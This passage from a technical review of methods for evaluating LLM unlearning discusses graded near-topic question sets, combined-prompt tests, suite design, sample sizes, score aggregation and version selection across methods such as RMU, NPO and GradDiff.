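The newly searched prompts don't measure progress well, because the search is designed to find failures. The adjacent prompts are more informative. Results on them vary widely, even though 100 of the 161 were in the retain set, and the model did worse after the second round than with no repair. Differences between training runs may explain much of this, given how much LLMU varied with the random seed.

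Protection was weak even on the prompts in the new retain set. In the first round, the share of the 600 searched prompts graded below 2 fell only from 89.7% to 62.0%. Ko and colleagues conclude that developers should predict which harmless knowledge is at risk before they unlearn, but they don't offer a method.

### Questions at graded distances

A graded question set can measure the failure rate at each distance from the removed topic, using the same questions for every method. Peleg and colleagues built one called SUITE, which has 16 tiers of questions for each removed topic, ordered from near to far. For the 1986 Challenger disaster, the nearest tier asks about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover other shuttles, other space missions and unrelated accidents. Tiers 11 to 15 never appear in training.

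SUITE also separates distance in meaning from similarity in wording. Some questions share a word with the removed topic but are about something else, such as one on the depth of Challenger Deep in the Pacific Ocean. Others copy the form of a question about the removed topic, such as "How many seconds did Usain Bolt take to finish the 100 metres?" A model grades the written answers.

Peleg and colleagues first unlearned the disaster from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with simpler training data, which lacked the nearest tier and the questions that control for wording. The table shows the percentage of retain questions that the models then answered correctly:

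| Method | General knowledge | Tiers 6–15 | Tiers 1–5 | The shuttle itself | Shared word, other subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86 | 47.6 | 36.0 | 44 | 70 |
| JensUn | 88 | 43.2 | 36.0 | 0 | 64 |
| RMU | 84 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 0 | 56 |
| NPO | 85 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 16 | 58 |
| GradDiff | 64 | 18.8 | 13.6 | 0 | 42 |

General-knowledge questions would have shown no damage in the JensUn, RMU and NPO models. But the JensUn and RMU models answered every shuttle question wrong, while doing about as well as the original model on the other nearby tiers. Averaging over all tiers would mostly hide such a narrow failure. The shuttle tier is small, and the original model itself answered fewer than half of its questions correctly, so the tier can show a collapse but not a slight decline.

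A single word triggers some of the failures. One question asked for the first letter to appear a second time in "Challenger", which is L. The RMU model repeated the word "Answer" instead. Peleg and colleagues found that the model reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to the lowercase word. This supports the earlier comparison between unlearning and planting a backdoor.

Training on SUITE's own data greatly helped some methods. GradDiff's accuracy over all retain questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original model, while NPO's stayed at about 40%. Questions nearest the removed topic remained the hardest to protect. After Peleg and colleagues removed four topics in turn, the five methods they compared scored between 17.3% and 38.7% on the nearest tier, where the original model scored 44.0%, although their MMLU scores had barely changed.

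A graded set contains only questions its authors thought to include, so it may miss the odd failures that a search finds. Its distances from the removed topic are also approximate. Peleg and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro sort the topics and corrected the order by hand, but the model being unlearned may connect topics differently.

### Two questions in one prompt

BLUR tests whether an unlearned model still answers a harmless question (the retain question) when the same prompt contains one it should fail (the forget question). For example, Hu and colleagues paired a question about Harry Potter with one about Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*. For WMDP, they turned the hazardous questions into open-ended ones and paired them with questions on college subjects such as astronomy and sociology. They then measured how much of the original model's answer to the retain question reappeared in the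 unlearned model's reply to the combined prompt.

After gradient ascent on WMDP, this word overlap was 0.23 when the retain question stood alone and 0.06 when it followed a hazardous question. Much of that drop comes from combining the questions rather than from unlearning. Ling and colleagues found that the original Zephyr-7B scored 0.24 on the combined prompts. It scored 1 on the retain questions alone because there the test compares its answers with themselves. A model given two questions words its reply differently and may reach the length limit before it gets to the second.

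A fairer measure divides each model's score on the combined prompts by the original model's score. By this measure, RA² keeps 70% of the original's overlap, RMU 54% and gradient ascent about 24%. The damage from unlearning is still large, but smaller than the raw scores suggest.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that joining two questions is only the simplest way to mix removed and retained material, and that some single questions belong to both sets. Their example is whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The treatment is legitimate, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential weapon. An evaluator has to decide how an unlearned model should answer such questions before counting a refusal as successful forgetting or damage.

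## What a capability suite for unlearned models should contain

Unlearning can damage a model in several ways, and no single test detects all of them, so evaluators combine tests into a suite. Existing suites differ most in how they check the abilities the model should have kept.

### The suites in use

Most suites come from papers that introduced a benchmark or a method. OpenUnlearning is instead a shared software platform for running many unlearning methods and metrics, and Singh and colleagues built their own experiments on its code. Fan and colleagues describe it as focused mainly on TOFU, whose questions concern 200 invented authors. The table compares how each suite tests retained abilities and leaves out its tests of forgetting:

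| Suite | The model picks an option | The model writes an answer that has a reference | Quality of open-ended text | Questions near the removed topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP paper | MMLU | – | MT-Bench, with a model judge | Related MMLU subjects such as virology |
| MUSE | – | Retain questions, by word overlap | – | Harry Potter fan-wiki questions |
| TOFU, in OpenUnlearning | – | Questions about other invented authors, by word overlap | – | The same questions |
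| RWKU | MMLU, TruthfulQA | Trivia and reasoning | Variety score | Subjects related to the removed people |
| Singh and colleagues | MMLU (5,000 questions) | Neighbouring events, with a model judge | Win rate (300 prompts), variety score | The same questions |
| Fan and colleagues | MMLU, MathQA, TruthfulQA | GSM8K, IFEval | – | – |
| SUITE | MMLU (2,000 questions) | General knowledge, with a model judge | Win rate (100 prompts), variety score (500 prompts) | 16 tiers, plus controls for wording |

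RWKU's TruthfulQA test probably belongs in the first column, judging by how broken models score on it. When Singh and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Phi-3 Mini, the two models that scored zero on reasoning and trivia both scored 22.8 on TruthfulQA, as one would expect if the scoring always recorded a choice.

Three suites fill every column, but RWKU checks open-ended text only for repetition. The other two, the suite that Singh and colleagues used and SUITE from Peleg and colleagues, also have a judged win rate. Their factual questions need answers of only a few words, and neither includes a task like GSM8K, where the model has to build on its own earlier steps. Fan and colleagues include GSM8K but no judged replies or questions near the removed topic. MUSE has no multiple-choice test. When Lee and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove news articles, the MUSE retain score fell from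 55.2 to 0, and nothing else in the suite could show whether the model had lost the facts or the ability to write them. None of the seven suites measures how damage grows with the length of a reply.

The suite should also vary the format of its questions, because the measured effect of unlearning can depend on the format. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) removed facts about famous people and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell in each format. Training the model to say "I don't know" cut that probability by 58% on direct questions and 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions, but by only 5% on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent cut it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% on multiple-choice questions. They attribute the gap partly to the answer letters, which don't appear as answers in the forget texts, so training never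 pushes their probability down.

Ye and colleagues treat it as a leak when removed knowledge survives in multiple-choice answers. The same effect may preserve multiple-choice scores on retain questions while the model's ordinary text deteriorates, although they didn't test that. Their benchmark, ORT, uses four formats on both the forget set and the retain set, but it measures the probability of a given answer, so the model writes nothing even when the question is open-ended.

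### Six layers

Six layers of tests would close most of these gaps. The tests that need the fewest resources should run on every version a team trains, and the most demanding only on the few versions still being considered.

The first layer is a fast screen. Letter scoring already computes the probability of every token after each MMLU question, so the evaluator can record the option probability mass without running the model again. The screen also measures the log-likelihood of the correct answers' full text and the share of degenerate outputs among 500 replies to everyday prompts. These measurements are meaningful only when compared with the original model's.

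Seo and Kim proposed measuring the option probability mass on MMLU, and Ling and colleagues used the other two measures to diagnose damaged models. Using all three to reject versions before more demanding tests is an inference from their results. A fall in this mass is only a reason to read the replies, since an undamaged chat model may begin with other words. A high share of degenerate replies is enough reason to discard a version.

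In the second layer, the model writes answers that a program or a matcher can check. The questions should include short factual ones, such as MMLU questions that make sense without their options, and multi-step GSM8K problems. Fan and colleagues recommend testing written answers alongside multiple choice, and their results show that MMLU can miss strengths as well as damage. DPO kept GSM8K and IFEval scores comparable to the original model's, an advantage over methods such as NPO that its MMLU accuracy did not clearly show.

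Everyday prompts without a reference answer need a model judge. Singh and colleagues propose comparing the unlearned model's replies with the original's, and the judge should see each pair in both orders.

No suite in the table has a separate layer of long outputs, so the case for adding one rests on how errors accumulate. If a model has a constant 0.1% risk of derailing at each token, sixty replies of 50 tokens have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure, and so do three replies of 1,000 tokens, because both total 3,000 tokens. Long replies are therefore no better at detecting damage when the risk is constant. They matter if the risk rises as the reply goes on, for instance because the model's own words trigger a disrupted state, and short replies can't show whether it does.

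An evaluator could ask for reports, stories or plans of at least 1,000 tokens and record where each reply becomes unreadable. If the risk of breaking down were the same at every token, the share of replies still readable would fall by the same proportion over each equal length of text. If that proportion rose later in the replies, the risk would be growing with length.

For near-forget prompts, the graded tiers of Peleg and colleagues are the best starting point because they test every method on the same questions. Prompts found by search differ from method to method, so they work better as examples to read.

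The suite should keep MMLU to test whether the model can recognise the right answer among the options. Singh and colleagues keep it only for comparison with older papers, but it also helps with diagnosis. If written answers fail while MMLU accuracy holds, the model probably still recognises much of the material. If both get worse, it has probably lost knowledge, though it may also be mishandling the answer letters.

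Some abilities fall outside these layers and need at least a small test of their own:

- **Instruction following:** IFEval, which Fan and colleagues use, checks whether replies obey verifiable instructions.
- **Calibration:** a model that gives its answers 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time.
- **Safety behaviour:** the model should still refuse the harmful requests that the original refused, and shouldn't start refusing harmless ones.
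- **Reading of supplied text:** the model should be able to answer questions about a passage in the prompt.

Lee and colleagues add that developers may want a model to keep its ability to learn from examples in the prompt and from further training, neither of which MUSE tests.

### How many prompts each layer needs

The standard error of a score from $n$ prompts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true rate. It is about 0.4 points for a full MMLU run at 58% accuracy. A win rate has its largest error when there are no ties and the true rate is 0.5. For rare failures, a more useful number is the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures in $n$ prompts at least 5% of the time, which is roughly $3/n$:

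| Prompts | Largest standard error of a win rate (points) | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 2.9 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 0.6% |
| 805 (all of AlpacaEval) | 1.8 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 0.1% |

A model that gives no broken replies on 500 test prompts may still break on 0.6% of prompts in use, which would be 6,000 broken replies a day at a million replies a day.

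In the main experiment of Singh and colleagues, the win rate was a more sensitive test than MMLU, despite its larger standard error. SimNPO lowered MMLU by 1.9 points, less than three times the standard error on 5,000 questions, and lowered the win rate by 0.40, about 14 times the largest possible standard error on 300 prompts.

These formulas assume that each prompt is an independent draw, but failures tend to cluster. Singh and colleagues checked whether their method, JensUn, made the model refuse harmless questions about neighbouring events. They asked 400 questions in ten wordings each, which gave 4,000 replies. Refusals made up 3.4% of the replies and repeated refusal words another 0.8%. But 88.2% of the questions never drew a refusal, so all the refusals came from about 47 questions. The combined rate also varied by subject, from 0.5% on space missions to 9.0% on events near the Cod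 Wars, a fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland. The effective sample size is therefore closer to 400 than to 4,000. An evaluator with a limited budget should add new questions before new wordings.

Adding prompts also doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Ling and colleagues' ten GradDiff runs had a standard deviation of about seven points on MMLU, far more than any error from the choice of questions. To compare methods and not just two particular models, a team has to train with several seeds per method.

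### Combining the scores

Papers often reduce a suite to one number. Dividing each score by the original model's makes the tests comparable, and the next step is usually an average. These are the results for five methods from Singh and colleagues' main experiment:

| Method | MMLU ratio | Win-rate ratio | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| RMU | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
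| NPO | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GradDiff | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| SimNPO | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

The harmonic mean of SimNPO's scores, 0.33, is closer to what a user would notice than the average, 0.58, because the judge almost never preferred its replies. A reader who saw only the average could conclude that SimNPO kept more than half of the model's ability.

The harmonic mean loses this advantage when a suite contains many similar tests. If SimNPO also scored 0.97 on three more multiple-choice exams, its average would rise to 0.81 and its harmonic mean to 0.55, even though the model had not changed. The evaluator should therefore combine the tests within each layer first and then combine the layers.

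Fan and colleagues do something close to this. They take one harmonic mean for the multiple-choice tests and another for the written tests, rank the twelve methods on both means and on two measures of forgetting, and average the four ranks. Ranks leave out the size of each gap, so a method slightly worse than its nearest rival looks the same as one that has collapsed. Broken models also rank well on forgetting, because a model that writes nothing usable gets the best possible entailment score on hazardous questions, which offsets its low rank on written utility. This may be part of why SimNPO came out strongest among the divergence-driven methods.

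A developer deciding whether to release a model can set a minimum score for each layer of the suite instead of combining the results into a single number. This is simpler, and a good MMLU score then can't make up for a failed layer.

### Choosing among trained versions

Researchers train many versions of an unlearned model and keep one, so the tests they choose by affect the result as much as the method does. A common choice is the version with the lowest forget score among those whose MMLU score stays close to the original's. Stronger settings lower the forget score and also tend to damage the text. MMLU barely registers that damage, so this rule favours the stronger settings. The searches by Singh and colleagues show the pattern:

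| Change in settings | Forget questions still answered (%) | MMLU (%) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, higher learning rate | 11 → 1 | 57.8 → 57.2 | 0.15 → 0.11 |
| KL to a refusal, higher learning rate | 66 → 1 | 58.8 → 57.2 | 0.42 → 0.35 |
| GradDiff, higher learning rate | 42 → 0 | 59.9 → 58.4 | 0.26 → 0.21 |
| GradDiff on RWKU, twice as many epochs | 22 → 9 | 61.6 → 61.8 | 0.42 → 0.35 |

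The win rate falls by little enough each time to be noise on 100 prompts, but it falls in all four cases. MMLU rises slightly in the last row, so a team that looked only at forgetting and MMLU would choose the longer training.

The same rule fails on SimNPO's six retain weights. The version with the highest MMLU score, 58.4%, also tied for the lowest forget score, so the rule would choose it, but its win rate of 0.06 was the lowest of the six. None of the six versions was a good choice, and the team could have found this out by using a judge or a repetition measure.

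The suite therefore has to run while the team is still choosing a model, not only on the final one. In MUSE, Lee and colleagues stopped unlearning at the first epoch in which the score on written retain answers fell below that of a model retrained without the forget set. One check per epoch was too few, because gradient ascent on news articles still ended with a score of 0, so the model must have collapsed within a single epoch. The threshold was also of little use on the Harry Potter books, where the original model scored 66.9, already below the retrained model's 74.5. Any method that didn't raise the score would have stopped after one epoch.

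Prompts for tuning must not come from the retain set that the model trains on, because scores on those prompts can hide damage. Peleg and colleagues found that after NPO, accuracy on the questions used in training rose from 27.7% to 76.5%, while accuracy on new questions at the same distances from the removed topic fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. Singh and colleagues tuned with reworded training questions and saw the same pattern. SimNPO scored 70.2% on the reworded questions, against the original model's 52.6%, but 45.4% on 100 new questions, against the original's 60.1%.

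The final score needs prompts that played no part in training or in choosing a version of the model. Suppose a team judges 40 versions on the same 100 prompts, every version has a true win rate of 0.40, and their errors are independent. The best version will score about 0.51 by luck, and the team will wrongly report that the model is undamaged. SUITE supports this separation by keeping some tiers out of training. It also has different language models write the training and evaluation wordings, so that a model can't gain from a familiar style.

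Evaluators should also test the model in the form users will get. Many developers quantise a model before release, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. Fan and colleagues quantised an RMU model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books to 4-bit precision. Its score on removed knowledge fell from 24.4 to 8.2, which looks like better forgetting, but its score on retained knowledge also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8. On WMDP, the same step lowered RMU's MMLU accuracy by only four points. A developer can't predict the loss from the full-precision model, so evaluators have to rerun the suite after quantisation and after each further removal request.

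### Cost, comparability and selective reporting

The main objection to such a suite is its cost. Singh and colleagues needed only about 15 minutes on two graphics processors for one JensUn run, but cost forced them to limit the number of judged prompts. Comparing 40 versions on all 805 AlpacaEval prompts in both orders would take 64,400 judgements. If the fast screen and the checkable questions leave ten versions, judging those on 100 prompts takes 2,000 judgements. Judging the best three on the other 705 prompts takes another 4,230. The total is about a tenth of the original number, and the final round uses only new prompts. The saving depends on the screen rejecting many versions, so it will be smaller for methods that rarely break the text.

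Scores are hard to compare across papers. The original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scores 59.6% on MMLU in one paper and 58.0% in another, a gap about as large as the damage reported for many methods. Every paper should therefore give the original model's score on each test. MMLU is still worth reporting because it is the test that most unlearning papers share.

Providers replace the models used as judges, so scores from different judges may not be comparable. When Singh and colleagues switched to a newer Gemini model as judge, forget accuracy moved by at most one point for the three models they checked. They tested only yes-or-no marking against a reference, and win rates may be more sensitive to the change. If researchers publish the replies as well as the scores, others can grade the replies again with a new judge.

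A more serious worry is that more metrics invite selective reporting. If five equally good methods compete on ten independent tests, any one of them has an 89% chance of coming first on at least one, and its developers can headline that result. But using fewer metrics doesn't remove the choice. Most of the WMDP papers that reported only multiple-choice results for retained ability had also selected a metric, one that hid the damage. A better safeguard is to fix the layers, the minimum scores and one main measure per layer before training starts, and to report every layer for every method. Readers can then notice if a result is missing. Having outsiders choose the tests also helps, because researchers who propose a method usually choose the tests for it.

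### Which layer would have caught which failure

The table lists failures in models whose broad knowledge scores mostly looked acceptable. The last is a failure that written answers didn't reveal. The table omits long outputs because none of these studies recorded where in a reply the text broke down.

| Model | Broad knowledge score (%) | Layer that shows the failure | Result in that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
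| LLaDA, random directions | MMLU 64.6 → 62.2 | Fast screen | Option probability mass 97.97% → 0.43% on WMDP questions |
| GradDiff, Zephyr-7B | MMLU 58.1 → 50.8 | Fast screen | All 500 replies degenerate |
| SimNPO, Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU 59.6 → 57.7 | Fast screen, judged replies | Variety score 637 → 101, win rate 0.10 |
| NPO, Qwen2.5-14B | MMLU 72, against 76 for RMU | Checkable generation | 0% on GSM8K, against 90% for RMU |
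| GradDiff, Phi-3 Mini | MMLU 63.4 → 61.6 | Checkable generation | Reasoning 37.6 → 7.3 |
| DPO, Phi-3 Mini | MMLU 63.4 → 61.9 | Judged replies, checkable generation | Win rate 0.20, neighbouring subjects 60.8% → 24.4% |
| RMU, Llama-3.2-3B | General knowledge 86 → 84 | Near-forget prompts | Questions about the shuttle itself 44% → 0% |
| RMU, Zephyr-7B | MMLU 58.1 → 56.4 | Near-forget prompts | MMLU after a WMDP question 55.9% → 29.4% |
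| LLMU, Mistral-7B | MMLU 53.5 → 51.2 | Near-forget prompts | Lowest grade on 38.5% of adjacent prompts |
| RMU, Qwen3-8B | MMLU 72.9 → 57.3 | MMLU | Written TruthfulQA answers only 34.9% → 32.9% |
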